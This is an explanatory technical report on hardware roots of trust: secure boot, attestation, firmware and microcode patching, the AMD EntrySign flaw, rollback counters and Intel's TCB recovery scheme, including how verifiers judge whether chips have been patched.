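# Patching, revocation and recovery after a hardware root of trust is broken

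## What a hardware root of trust is and how it can break

A hardware root of trust is the set of code, keys and circuits inside a chip that the rest of a system trusts without any other component checking it. Laptops, cars, servers and AI accelerators contain one. In secure boot, the root of trust lets a machine start only software that an approved party has signed. In attestation, it produces a signed statement about the chip's identity and the software the chip runs, which a remote party can check before trusting the machine with anything valuable.

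A hardware root of trust usually includes a boot ROM, protected storage for keys, and hardware that separates privileged code and memory from everything else, according to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security modules in vehicles. The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs, and the manufacturer fixes it in the silicon. Keys are often stored in fuses, which are bits that can be programmed only once. A fuse can also hold a setting or one step of a version counter.

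The root of trust is part of the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of all components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Intel describes the TCB of SGX, its technology for running protected programs, as a mix of platform software and processor firmware, which can change after sale, and processor logic, which cannot. This mix causes most of the difficulties discussed below. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) note in *MJOLNIR* that a bug in a root of trust can undermine every system that relies on it, and that some of these bugs can never be patched.

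### From power-on to the verifier's decision

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust inside datacenter chips, so readers can follow how it works step by step. The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open-source chip designs, maintains it. A 2023 talk at Hot Chips, a processor conference, named Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia as founding partners.

When the chip powers on, its reset logic releases Caliptra's small processor before almost anything else, and that processor starts executing the boot ROM. Nothing checks the ROM, so every later step depends on the assumption that it is correct.

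The ROM then decides whether to run the next piece of code, the firmware, which the vendor can replace after sale. The firmware comes with the vendor's public key and a signature. Because an attacker could also supply a key, the ROM first computes a hash of the public key (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes) and compares it with a 384-bit hash in the fuses. The ROM checks the signature only if the two hashes match. According to the CHIPS Alliance's ROM documentation, neighbouring fuses mark individual vendor keys as retired and hold a security version number (SVN), a counter that the vendor raises with security fixes. The counter is meant to prevent rollback, the reinstallation of an old, vulnerable version whose signature is still valid. The machine's owner also signs the firmware, and if the fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra rejects firmware without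 that owner's signature.

Once accepted, Caliptra's firmware runs in two stages, a loader and then a runtime that handles more than 100 different commands from the rest of the chip. A server processor has more replaceable code. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's technology for virtual machines that the cloud operator cannot read, lists the bootloader, operating system and SNP firmware of a separate security processor on the die, plus the microcode of the main cores. Microcode is low-level processor code that a signed update can replace, but only until the next power-off.

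During the same boot, the chip builds up its identity. Each Caliptra chip has a unique root secret, stored encrypted in its fuses. At power-on, hardware decrypts the secret, derives the chip's first key from it and immediately wipes the decrypted copy. Before each later piece of code runs, the chip mixes a hash of it, called a measurement, into the next key, so altered firmware ends up with different keys. In OpenTitan, another open design, which ships in Chromebooks, the first derivation also uses the chip's debug state and a hash of the boot ROM, as specified in OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*. At the factory, the vendor signs a certificate for the chip's first public key so outsiders can verify that the key belongs to a genuine device. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification sets that certificate to expire on December 31, 9999.

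The chip signs attestations with a private key called its attestation key. On AMD's processors, the signed report is about a kilobyte long. It contains the hash of the software that the virtual machine started with, the firmware and microcode versions, usually a chip identifier, and 64 bytes that software inside the virtual machine can fill with anything. The software commonly uses those 64 bytes to return a random number that the other side has just sent, which shows that the report is not a replay of an old one.

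The verifier is the remote party that checks the attestation and decides whether to trust the chip. Asad and colleagues break its work into six steps. It receives the report, reads out the chip identifier and versions, and fetches the matching certificates from AMD. It then checks that the certificates lead back to a copy of AMD's root key that it already holds and that AMD has not revoked them (declared them invalid). Fifth, it checks the signature on the report. Sixth, it compares the software hash with the one it expects, confirms that debugging is off, and rejects firmware versions below a minimum it chooses. Implementers can neglect this last step, but it is necessary because a valid signature shows only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware.

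Policy determines what happens next. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference model for attestation. It separates the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result, though one organisation may play both roles. A system that fails can lose some of its access, be taken out of service, or be sent for repair.

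AI hardware has the same chain. According to ACM Queue, Nvidia's H100 accelerator has a root of trust on the die, a secure and measured boot, and a signed attestation report. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, explain that a verifier service run by Nvidia compares this report with reference measurements, checks the status of the certificates and returns a signed verdict.

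The verifier infers the chip's state from a signature, some certificates and some version numbers, without ever looking inside the chip.

### Four breaks

That inference can fail in four places, and the damage differs a good deal between them.

Break A is a flaw in updatable code. Caliptra's runtime firmware, for example, accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller had the privilege to issue them, which allowed denial of service or arbitrary reads and writes of memory. The vendor's signature on such firmware is genuine, so the ROM correctly accepts it despite the flaw. Such flaws seem to be common. MacDonald and colleagues studied 34 known security-relevant bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, of which 15 were errors such as missing authorisation or faulty signature checks. Their AI-based search of Caliptra and two similar projects found 64 more that the maintainers had not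 known about. Their count is generous, since it includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further capability, such as physical access, and one of the six targets was a hardware design rather than firmware. Even so, anyone who deploys a root of trust should probably plan for break A as a routine event.

In break B, the flaw is in the boot ROM or in fixed circuitry, so every chip of the model has it from the day of manufacture. MITRE's *CWE-1310*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, describes a 2021 contest design in which a wiring mistake made the chip always read its original ROM instead of the patchable copy. Some designs reserve fuses for small ROM patches, but MITRE cautions that these are limited in size and number, and that some of the code that authenticates the patches can never be patched.

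Break C is a leaked device secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software, which let them forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version. The chip does not need to be running that version, or arguably running at all, because anyone can now copy the secret. The forged report passes all the verifier's checks, so the verifier reaches a false conclusion.

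The Milan case also shows that one break can cause another. Flaws in the processor's own boot and fuse handling exposed the secret, and AMD patched the initial entry point, as Asad and colleagues report. The patch blocked this route on chips whose secret was still safe, but it could not protect secrets already copied, and a verifier has no obvious way to tell which chips those came from.

Break D is a leaked vendor signing key. If a thief copies the private key with which a vendor signs firmware, every chip whose fuses hold the matching hash will accept the thief's firmware as the vendor's own, even though the chips have no defect. Other vendor keys are worth stealing too. AMD's root certificate key certifies the keys that certify individual chips, so a thief who had it could certify chips that do not exist. AMD keeps that key in dedicated security hardware, and Asad and colleagues list the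 soundness of AMD's key management among the things a customer has to trust.

A leaked root secret compromises only one chip because each chip's secret is unique, though the extraction method may work on every chip of the model. A ROM flaw or a stolen firmware key affects every chip of the model immediately.

### Four kinds of recovery

When people say a vendor has "fixed" a broken chip, they can mean four different things. Repair changes the chip so that attackers can no longer exploit the flaw. Proof shows a verifier that the chip has been repaired. Exclusion means that verifiers stop accepting the chip, whatever its state. Replacement swaps it for another chip.

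In an invented example, a hospital sends patient records only to servers that pass attestation, and it rents four servers with the same chip. Version 7 of the chip's firmware has a flaw, so the vendor releases version 8, and the hospital raises the minimum version it accepts to 8.

- On server 1 the operator installs version 8. The chip reports version 8 and the hospital accepts it, so this server has both repair and proof.
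- On server 2 the operator also installs version 8, but an intruder copied the root secret while version 7 was running. The code on the chip is now sound. A report of version 8, however, could equally well come from the intruder's laptop, and a hospital that knows of the theft has to refuse it. The chip is repaired and cannot prove it.
- Nobody updates server 3. The hospital refuses it, which is exclusion without repair. The server works as well as ever for any customer who does not ask for an attestation.
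- The operator pulls the chip out of server 4 and fits a new one. The old chip is exactly as vulnerable as before, and may turn up on the second-hand market.

Break C makes possible a worse case than Server 2, in which a chip still runs version 7 while somebody who has the chip's secret issues reports that it runs version 8. Those reports appear to prove a repair that never happened.

A milder form of the gap between repairing a machine and proving it is repaired occurs in ordinary operation. After a firmware update, an AMD chip may keep signing with the old version's key until AMD's servers can supply a certificate for the new one, and a strict verifier will reject the patched machine in the meantime. Intel warns that a fully updated SGX machine may still not be reported as "UpToDate", because some advisories also depend on settings such as hyper-threading, which runs two threads on one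 core. Intel also describes a grace period in which verifiers keep accepting machines that lack the update, since an immediate cut-off could deny service to a large share of users, though whether this is sensible depends on who the users are.

### Two kinds of owner

Most engineering around roots of trust assumes that the owner wants the chip to be secure. A bank that runs its own servers is a simple example. It is defending against intruders, and it will install a patch as soon as it can do so without breaking something. Proof is useful to the bank mainly for auditing its own machines.

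The second kind of owner is the adversary. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships devices containing a machine-learning model and wants to keep the model's details from attackers, who may include the customer. The same conflict arises whenever a chip enforces a rule that its owner wants to escape. This owner has physical access to the chip, controls its power and network connection, and has as much time as he likes.

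Existing designs only partly defend against a hostile owner. AMD's scheme treats the cloud company as an adversary when it operates the host software, but customers still have to trust the company not to attack the silicon. Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022) surveyed some thirty designs for protected execution in *SoK* and found none that defends against an attacker who physically invades the chip. Caliptra's threat model covers physical attacks that leave the package closed and excludes those that open it. The CHIPS Alliance also states that a physical adversary can trivially nullify any recovery or update capability, wherever the designers put it. The bank faces such an adversary only if someone breaks in, whereas a hostile owner normally has physical access.

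A firmware fix removes a danger for the bank, but it takes a capability away from the hostile owner, who has several ways to avoid it. He can leave it uninstalled. If it is a microcode update, he can switch the machine off and start it again without the update, unless the chip requires it. He can try a rollback, which *CoVE* (Sahita, Patra and colleagues, 2023), a design for protected virtual machines on RISC-V processors, lists among the threats that a platform has to consider. He can also extract the root secret before the patch is released, and his forged reports will then look the same whether or not he installs it.

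A verifier can exclude a chip without its owner's cooperation, but this affects the owner only if he wants something the verifier controls, such as the decryption key for next year's model. An owner who already has all the software he needs and keeps the chip offline loses nothing when the verifier stops accepting its signature.

Vendors have recovered from breaks many times, but nearly always with owners who wanted the recovery to work. Owners of AI chips may not want recovery to work if the chips have built-in controls on who may use them or for what. After each of the four breaks, which kinds of recovery remain available, and how long do they take? Do they still work against a hostile owner, or does a single break permanently remove the controls from chips already sold?

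## Repairing shipped chips with microcode and firmware updates

Of the four breaks, a flaw in updatable code is the easiest for vendors to repair, because the chip can already accept a fix. A security processor's firmware is stored in the board's flash memory and can be replaced much like any other software. Microcode defines how a processor breaks complex instructions into simpler internal steps. Most of it is stored in read-only memory, but an update loaded into a small writable memory on the chip can override parts of it. A vendor can therefore change how a finished processor executes instructions. Intel introduced microcode updates with the Pentium Pro in 1995, a year after a division bug in the original Pentium showed the need for them.

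### How an update reaches the processor

The vendor signs and encrypts each update, and the processor checks the signature before accepting the contents. The encryption hides the contents from competitors and attackers, but also from customers. According to *CustomProcessingUnit* (2023), a workshop paper on Intel's microcode, this secrecy prevents independent auditing. Owners can confirm that an update came from Intel, but they usually have to rely on Intel's description of what it does.

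Intel reminds Linux users that a power reset wipes the update, so the machine has to load it again at every boot. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* lists the points at which this can happen. First, before running any instructions from the BIOS, the board firmware that starts the machine, the processor looks up a table in the BIOS flash chip and loads any matching update it finds there. The BIOS can also load one itself before it sets up the main memory. Some features, including SGX, need another load late in the BIOS phase, because the update then checks the memory configuration and other settings. Next, the operating system compares versions and loads its own copy if that is newer. Finally, an administrator can load an update while the machine is running, which requires all the cores to pause together.

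Intel prefers the early load points because some components of an update take effect only if they are loaded by a certain stage. A few wait for the next restart. The same file can therefore repair more or less of the chip depending on what loads it and when. Loading from the operating system is still useful where the BIOS is out of date. *The Linux Microcode Loader*, part of the kernel's documentation, mentions boards whose makers have stopped supporting them.

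A microcode update loaded into a running machine can also take effect only in part. *Runtime Microcode Update* (Intel, 2023), a paper on planned processors, describes a status register that shows whether this happened and whether failed authentication was the reason. By then the processor may already be reporting the new revision number, so that number alone is slightly weaker evidence of repair than it looks.

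### What microcode can work around, and the cost

Microcode can work around many hardware faults by changing what an instruction does, although it cannot add a wire or enlarge a buffer.

Many recent faults come from speculation. The processor guesses which work will be needed next, does it early, and discards the result if the guess was wrong, but traces of the discarded work stay in its internal buffers, where another program may be able to read them. Some updates give software a way to clean up these traces. Intel's guidance describes one component that adds a control register for speculation and another that makes an existing instruction, VERW, clear certain buffers as a side effect. AMD took the same approach to TSA, a later flaw of this type. The Xen Project's *Advisory 471* explains that the microcode added the clearing to VERW, and that Xen, a program that runs virtual machines, then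 had to be changed to issue the instruction at suitable points. Loading the microcode without updating Xen therefore does not repair the machine.

An update can also make cores take turns using a shared resource, as Intel's did in 2020 after researchers found that one core could read random numbers another had just fetched. Other updates correct a faulty instruction. In October 2025 AMD released microcode to fix a failure of RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random numbers, on its EPYC 9005 server processors, about a month before the target date for the corresponding BIOS update. The smaller EPYC 4005 had no microcode option, so its owners needed the BIOS update.

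The bluntest remedy is to switch off the faulty feature. The example with the best-known performance loss is Downfall, a 2023 flaw in several generations of Intel processors. The flaw was in the GATHER instruction, which collects scattered values from memory in one operation, and it could expose data belonging to other programs, including those SGX was supposed to protect. Intel's update disabled the optimisation behind the leak. *microcode the ghost in the silicon* (2023), a post on a personal blog, puts the loss at up to 50% in workloads that use AVX, Intel's instructions for processing many numbers at once. A personal blog is a weak source for this figure, which is also a worst case. Programs that seldom use GATHER should lose far less. Intel warns in its guidance, without giving numbers, that updates may affect performance and that the effect may depend on when the machine loads them.

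The slowdown matters for recovery because it falls on the owner, who has to choose between security and speed. A bank will often accept the slowdown, but an owner who never cared about the leak has a reason to skip the update.

### Rollback and version counters

Rollback to an older version works because a vendor cannot withdraw its signature from a file it has released. Microcode is easy to roll back because cutting the power returns the processor to the version the BIOS supplies.

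The simplest defence against a microcode downgrade is for the processor to compare version numbers. Intel notes that some updates, once loaded, prevent the processor from loading a lower revision. A reset generally clears the loaded microcode, however, and presumably this restriction too. Where the processor allows a lower revision, loading it may not undo everything the higher one changed.

Honest operators also sometimes want to return to an older microcode version, for instance because a new update makes their servers unstable. Intel's 2023 paper describes a scheme meant to allow this. Microcode gets a security version number (SVN), separate from the ordinary revision number, and a minimum value for it. A "deferred commit" separates loading an update from committing to its SVN, so an operator can try the new version before giving up the old one. Before going back, the operator must also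 ensure that no running program relies on a feature the older update lacks, or that program may malfunction.

A chip needs permanent storage to keep its minimum version number through a power cut, and designers usually use fuses. Caliptra's ROM, for example, refuses firmware whose security version number (SVN) is below the number in the fuses. A burned fuse cannot be restored, so the counter cannot use ordinary binary, where going from 01 to 10 would require resetting a burned fuse. Designers can instead burn one more fuse at each step and count the burned ones, but then *n* fuses allow only *n* increases. If a chip has 16 fuses for its firmware counter and the vendor raises the counter twice a year, the fuses run out after eight years. From then on, the chip will accept every later version that carries the final number, however flawed.

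A vendor can raise the counter only a limited number of times, so it has to ration the increases, usually by saving them for serious flaws and letting several smaller fixes share a number. But the chip accepts any version with the current number, so an attacker can still go back to an older one. If the vendor misjudged a serious flaw as minor, an attacker can restore the flawed version until the next increase.

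The other difficulty is that burning a fuse cannot be undone. If a server burns the fuse as soon as it receives version 9, and version 9 then fails to start on that model of board, the chip will reject version 8, which worked, and be unable to run version 9. Unless the vendor can produce a working version 10 and deliver it without relying on the failed firmware, that chip and every other chip that received the update will be permanently unusable. It is safer to start the new version, confirm that it works, and then burn the fuse. Rollback remains possible until the fuse is burned, and a careful operator may wait weeks before burning it. Someone who gains control of the fuses could also deliberately disable a chip by raising the counter beyond any existing version.

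A minimum version in the verifier's policy has neither problem, because the verifier can raise it any number of times and lower it again after a mistake. But the policy does not change the chip itself.

### A flaw in the check itself: EntrySign

Everything so far assumes that the processor can tell a genuine update from a forged one. On 25 September 2024, researchers at Google reported to AMD that its Zen processors could not. Solar Designer (2025), who maintains the oss-security mailing list, reproduced Google's advisory there when Google and AMD made the flaw, which became known as EntrySign, public on 3 February 2025. CVE-2024-56161 covers the consequences for AMD's protected virtual machines, and CVE-2024-36347 covers the processor in general.

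When a Zen processor receives an update, it hashes the public key that came with the update to check that the key is AMD's, and it hashes the update's contents to check that they are what AMD signed. Someone who could find a different input with the same hash could defeat both checks, but a proper hash function makes that infeasible for everyone.

AMD had used a function called CMAC instead. CMAC is designed for two parties who share a secret key and want to confirm that a message came from one of them. It protects against outsiders who lack the key, but someone who has the key can work out a second message that gives the same result. In Google's technical write-up of March 2025, which Solar Designer quoted at length, the researchers point out that every Zen processor needs the same key to check the same updates, so a leak from one processor would compromise all that share it. They thought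 it safe to assume that such a key would not stay secret forever. The key in an old Zen 1 processor turned out to be an example key published in an American standard for CMAC, and AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4.

With that key, the researchers could pass off their own public key as AMD's and reuse a genuine update's signature on a forged one. In their demonstration, they changed RDRAND, another random-number instruction, so that it always returned 4. They also made it mark each result as invalid so that correctly written programs would ignore it.

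To use the flaw, an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine itself, outside any virtual machine. This is a serious limitation on a company's own server, where such an attacker already controls most of what matters, though even there the flaw gave attackers more power than ordinary administrator rights. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025), a notice from a maker of server boards, lists among the possible losses the integrity of instruction execution and system management mode, a highly privileged mode in which the board's firmware handles low-level tasks. The limitation offers customers little protection in a cloud, because the company that runs the host has administrator rights by definition, and SEV-SNP exists to protect customers from that company. AMD rated the flaw as high severity and gave its potential impact as the loss of SEV-based protection.

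Google's advisory named Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 on 7 April 2025, so the list now runs from the EPYC 7001 servers of 2017 to the EPYC 9005 and includes Ryzen desktop processors. AMD said it had received no reports of attacks, and MiTAC's *Security Center* (2025), another server maker's notice page, repeated this in June. This is mildly reassuring at best, because forged microcode disappears when the power goes off and runs below the software that might look for it.

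### How AMD repaired the check

AMD wrote a new validation routine with a secure hash function and delivered it as microcode. According to the catalogue entries, the flaw is in the processor's ROM, which no update can rewrite, so the old check returns after every power-off until the new routine loads. AMD therefore paired the microcode with an update to the security processor, which starts before the main cores. Google says this update ensures that the new routine is in place before the main cores can attempt to load a tampered patch.

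For this reason, the repair had to ship in a BIOS update. Cooper, a Xen maintainer, wrote in *Xen Security Notice 2* (2025) that a firmware update was the only complete fix. As a stopgap, Xen and Linux both added a check that compares each microcode file with a list of hashes of files known to come from AMD. The check can protect a clean machine but, as Cooper warned, not one that an attacker has already compromised. He later wrote that the people most at risk had been administrators who tried to improve their security by loading newer microcode from community collections, believing the processor would reject anything AMD had not signed.

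A customer who rents a virtual machine cannot inspect the host's BIOS. AMD's bulletin lists the versions to look for and, for the two generations in the middle of the table, the minimum value for the SNP firmware entry in the attestation report.

| EPYC generation | Fix released to manufacturers | Minimum microcode | SNP firmware value in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7001 (Naples) | 13 December 2024 | 0x08001278 | none listed |
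| 7002 (Rome) | 13 December 2024 | 0x0830107D | none listed |
| 7003 (Milan) | 13 December 2024 | 0x0A0011DB | 0x18 |
| 9004 (Genoa) | 16 December 2024 | 0x0A101154 | 0x17 |
| 9005 (Turin) | target April 2025 | 0x0B002147 | none listed |

Variants within a generation, such as Milan-X, have their own microcode numbers. AMD now routinely publishes this kind of listing, and its May 2026 bulletin on later EPYC flaws also has a column of values for SNP attestation. TCB recovery addresses how a verifier can be sure that a chip is not falsely claiming these values.

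The administrator of an ordinary machine can check its microcode only by the revision number that the processor reports. *EntrySign* (2026), by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, explains how to read the number and compare it with AMD's table. This check is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the machine, because the number passes through the microcode being checked.

### Machines without the new BIOS

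The new check left processors with an old BIOS unable to load microcode that AMD has issued only in the new format, because they cannot verify it. Canonical reports that if an older Linux kernel tries to load it anyway, the machine may revert to the microcode version in its outdated BIOS and lose fixes it already had. In October 2025 AMD added a second set of files for unrepaired Zen 3 and Zen 4 machines. According to Solar Designer's summary of AMD's note, these files bring the microcode to the highest level that does not include the signing fix, and the unrepaired machines will get no further updates.

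Updated kernels detect an old BIOS and choose the last compatible file. Ubuntu lists 13 relevant Linux changes over six kernel releases, and several of the changes correct earlier ones. According to AMD's bulletin, once the fix is installed on Naples and Rome, its two oldest server generations, nobody can load microcode over the BIOS version. Any later microcode repair for those machines has to come as another BIOS update.

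Chapman (2025), who administers a number of AMD systems, realised from AMD's note that many machines would never receive another microcode update unless their owners replaced the BIOS. On most boards that means re-entering every setting by hand, and a minority of boards may never get a new BIOS. He was interested in projects that load newer microcode on such machines anyway, which requires the administrator to switch off Linux's list of approved files. Chapman conceded that this is ugly and risky, but argued that the danger of running without new fixes grows every year and may eventually exceed the danger of bypassing the vendor's process. It is hard to say when that would happen. An administrator who does this has to trust the source of the file, because neither the processor nor the operating system checks it any longer.

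### When repair is possible

AMD repaired EntrySign even though the flaw was in the mechanism that accepts microcode updates. Such a repair seems to require that the code that checks the update is either sound or replaceable before an attacker can exploit it. The flawed check was in ROM, but AMD could still update code that ran earlier in the boot. If the flaw had been in the first check, with no earlier code that AMD could change, the chip would have accepted a forged update as readily as a genuine one.

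The repair must also reach machines before attackers learn to exploit the flaw. In January 2025, while the flaw was still secret, the board maker Asus mentioned the fix in the notes to a BIOS release, then deleted the mention within a day or so. By then hobbyists were discussing how to extract microcode from such files. On 5 March Google published its tools, and Cooper counted four known updates from a source other than AMD, all fairly harmless. An intruder who got in before the repair would lose his forged microcode at the next power-off, unless he had also altered the BIOS to load it again, but he would keep any secrets he had read.

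The condition is much harder to meet when the owner is hostile, because he owns the BIOS flash chip. He can decline the new BIOS, or restore the old one if the board allows it, and his processor will then accept forged updates at every boot for as long as it works. AMD cannot update the machine without his cooperation. By refusing, he loses only the new microcode and anything that a verifier may withhold from him.

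## Trusted computing base recovery: proving that a chip has been patched

After EntrySign, AMD told customers on Milan servers to look for the value 0x18 in the SNP firmware entry of the attestation report. That value is useful only if a machine with older firmware cannot produce a report containing it. But an intruder who copied the signing key while the old firmware was running could write the new value into forged reports.

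The vendor therefore has to change the key along with the firmware, so that a thief who has the old key cannot derive the new one. Chip designers do this by deriving a separate key for each security version. Intel calls the complete procedure TCB recovery, which updates the TCB in a way that lets verifiers tell updated chips from the rest.

### A key for each security version

In simplified form, the scheme starts from the chip's root secret R and a maximum SVN, N, which the designers choose in advance. The hardware computes the key for version N from R, and the key for each lower version by hashing the key above it:

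K(N) = F(R)

K(n−1) = H(K(n))

F and H are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. To get the key for version n, the hardware applies H to K(N) a total of N − n times.

Before the chip starts firmware with SVN n, the layer beneath that firmware computes K(n), passes on only that key, and blocks access to R and K(N) until the next reset. The firmware can apply H repeatedly to K(n) to get K(n−1), K(n−2) and so on, but it would have to reverse H to get K(n+1).

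Suppose that N is 16 and that an attacker uses a flaw in version 5 to copy K(5). The attacker can now compute the keys for versions 1 to 4. The vendor releases a fixed version with its SVN raised to 6. At the next boot, the hardware hashes K(16) ten times instead of eleven and passes K(6) to the new firmware. The attacker knows that H(K(6)) equals K(5), but finding K(6) from K(5) means inverting the hash function, which is infeasible if the function is good.

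K(6) never leaves the chip. The chip uses it to generate a key pair, and the vendor issues a certificate that lists the public key and SVN 6. A verifier then sends a random number and asks for a report signed with a key certified for SVN 6 or higher, which the patched chip can supply. The attacker can still sign a report with the SVN 5 key pair and write "SVN 6" in its body, but the verifier rejects it because the certificate lists SVN 5.

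If the vendor accepted any new public key authenticated with the chip's old key, an attacker who had the old key could submit one of his own. To avoid this, the vendor can keep a copy of a secret from the chip's manufacture and compute the new public key itself.

The updated chip can still derive K(5) by design. Programs often seal data, which means encrypting it for storage under a key that only they, on that chip, can derive. They still need to read that data after an update. In SGX, a new TCB can therefore access the sealing keys of older TCBs, so that data can be migrated, but an older TCB cannot access the keys of newer ones (Anati, 2016, *TEE*, a set of slides by an Intel engineer).

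The same rule makes rollback visible. An owner who reinstalls version 5 gets K(5) and can prove only that the chip runs version 5. This doesn't require burning a fuse, so the vendor does not need to limit how often it raises the version number.

### Where Intel's design departs from the chain

Intel's SGX protects individual programs, called enclaves, and its newer TDX protects whole virtual machines. Neither uses a single counter. According to Intel's processor manual, each enclave has a 16-bit security version number (SVN), chosen by whoever signs the enclave, and the processor has a 128-bit value called CPUSVN. This value reflects the versions of the microcode and of the authenticated code modules, which are Intel-signed programs that the processor runs in a protected mode, for instance during boot. CPUSVN is not an integer, and software cannot compare two CPUSVN values to see which is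 greater.

The processor releases keys for an earlier CPUSVN only if none of its elements is higher than the matching element of the current CPUSVN. In a simplified example, a machine with microcode at level 7 and a code module at level 3 is at (7, 3). After a microcode update it is at (8, 3) and can still get the keys for (7, 3). Neither a machine at (7, 3) nor one at (6, 4) can get the keys for the other's version, so the versions are only partially ordered.

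Enclaves also do not receive one key and hash their way down. They ask for each key with a dedicated instruction, EGETKEY, and state the SVN they want. The processor returns an error if that SVN is invalid, Intel notes. Otherwise it computes roughly

K = CMAC(M, requested SVNs, identity of the enclave, type of key)

where M is a secret inside the processor. CMAC is the function that AMD misused in EntrySign. Here it does the job for which its designers intended it, because M is different in each chip and attackers do not have it. A stolen key for one SVN gives no help in computing the key for another.

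This design relies more heavily on a check than the simple chain does. In the chain, version 5 firmware never has the material for K(6), whereas the circuitry behind EGETKEY can compute keys for many versions and uses a comparison to decide which to release. Anati's slides also mention a one-way derivation from the hardware's root key whenever the firmware or hardware SVN changes, so Intel apparently does not depend on the comparison alone.

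For attestation, the important key is the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel describes as unique to the processor (or to a multi-processor platform) and to its TCB. One of Intel's own enclaves uses it to certify the attestation key, which another enclave uses to sign reports. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, a privacy-software vendor's documentation, explains that the processor derives the certification key from a root provisioning key, of which Intel keeps a copy. Intel can therefore compute the public half of the certification key for a new TCB level and issue the certificate without trusting anything the chip sends. But a thief who obtained Intel's copies of the root keys could compute the certification keys of all those processors for every TCB level, past and future.

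Anati described an older, anonymous Intel scheme in which the machine itself had to contact an Intel server and register a new key pair each time its hardware or firmware SVN increased. Intel now supports only one form of remote attestation for SGX, which uses ordinary digital signatures and certificates.

### From advisory to signed reference data

Intel tracks and numbers its trusted computing base recoveries on the page *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*. Recoveries 17 to 21 took place between February 2024 and February 2026 and covered 24 security advisories.

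A TCB recovery event becomes public when its advisories are published, and Intel generally discloses a flaw only after a fix is available. The fix raises the SVN of the affected component, and the steps an operator must take before a verifier can see the increase depend on the component. In the table below, a warm reset restarts the machine without cutting the power, and a cold reset cuts the power.

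| Component that Intel fixed | What the operator installs | What makes the new version show in attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode that only the BIOS can deliver | New BIOS | A restart with the new BIOS |
| Microcode that the operating system can load (SGX) | New microcode | An update instruction after all enclaves have shut down, or a warm reset |
| Microcode that the operating system can load (TDX) | New microcode | Live-update support in the software that runs the virtual machines, or a warm reset |
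| Authenticated code module used at boot | New BIOS | A cold reset |
| TDX module | New module | Live-update support, or a warm reset |
| Intel's own supporting enclaves | New enclaves | Reloading them, with no restart |

All enclaves must be shut down because an enclave that started under vulnerable microcode may already be under an attacker's control, and it should not be able to request keys that belong to the new version.

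In Event 20, in August 2025, Intel used the microcode route to fix a serious memory flaw in its Xeon 6 processors. It published the updated microcode in a public GitHub repository and announced that a TCB recovery would follow. The operating system could load this fix, but two other flaws in the same event required a new BIOS on the same processors, so TDX operators still needed a BIOS update to complete the recovery.

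Intel then issues certificates for the new TCB level, along with new signed reference data for verifiers, which it calls TCB info. Fortanix, a company that sells software for protected computing, describes TCB info as a summary of which security updates exist and which versions are insecure. Intel signs a new edition with each security update. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) summarises the standard vocabulary, in which the certificates are "endorsements" and the lists of acceptable values are "reference values". A verifier needs the certificate to establish which version the chip has, and the reference data to establish whether that version is good enough.

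### Verdicts

The verifier compares the component versions with the levels in the reference data, finds the highest level that the machine fully meets, and reads the status of that level. Intel defines six status values for its verification service, Trust Authority.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has the latest firmware and software, and no known advisory applies |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The machine is fully patched, but the protected program itself needs changes |
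| ConfigurationNeeded | The machine is fully patched, but the operator must change a hardware setting |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | The machine is fully patched, and both of these remain to be done |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks updates that the latest recovery requires |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The machine lacks updates and also needs a change of settings |

The SWHardeningNeeded status can remain even after developers have made all the requested changes. According to Intel, its reference data does not allow a verifier to assess whether a particular enclave includes the software mitigations. The verifier has to check that separately, for instance by recognising the hash of a program version that has them.

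The relying party decides which verdicts to accept. Under the older anonymous scheme, Intel's server verified every report and applied the same grace period to everyone, although some software vendors wanted a longer one and others wanted none. Relying parties can now fetch the reference data and run the comparison themselves. They can set a minimum date for the TCB level, allow or forbid particular advisories, or accept an outdated machine for a limited time. One sample policy in Intel's documentation accepts an outdated machine until seven months after the date of its TCB level.

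Such tolerance is often reasonable, and Intel describes verdicts other than UpToDate as relatively common just after a recovery. But a verifier that accepts OutOfDate also accepts reports signed with a stolen key. In the worked example above, the vendor's certificate for version 5 is still genuine and the attacker's signature still verifies, so his report receives the verdict OutOfDate. TCB recovery lowers the status of an old key without cancelling it, so it improves security only when verifiers act on the lower status.

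The reference data can also be wrong. After event 19, in May 2025, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel admitted in the post *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that the new data was "over-enforcing". It required a BIOS update for the best verdict where microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Some properly repaired machines would therefore have received a worse verdict than they should have.

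An error in the other direction affected events 18 and 20. Intel's verification library could omit some of the advisories that applied to a machine's TDX module. The verdict and its date were correct, but a verifier whose policy forbids certain advisories could have admitted a machine because the relevant one was missing from the list. Intel released a corrected library in late 2025. In August 2026, Intel (2026) published a medium-severity advisory about the same library returning too little detail for customers' security checks, which may well be the same problem.

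### TCB recovery 21

Event 21 began on 10 February 2026 and concerned only TDX. The fault was in the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a special processor mode, manages the protected virtual machines and keeps the cloud company's software out of customers' memory.

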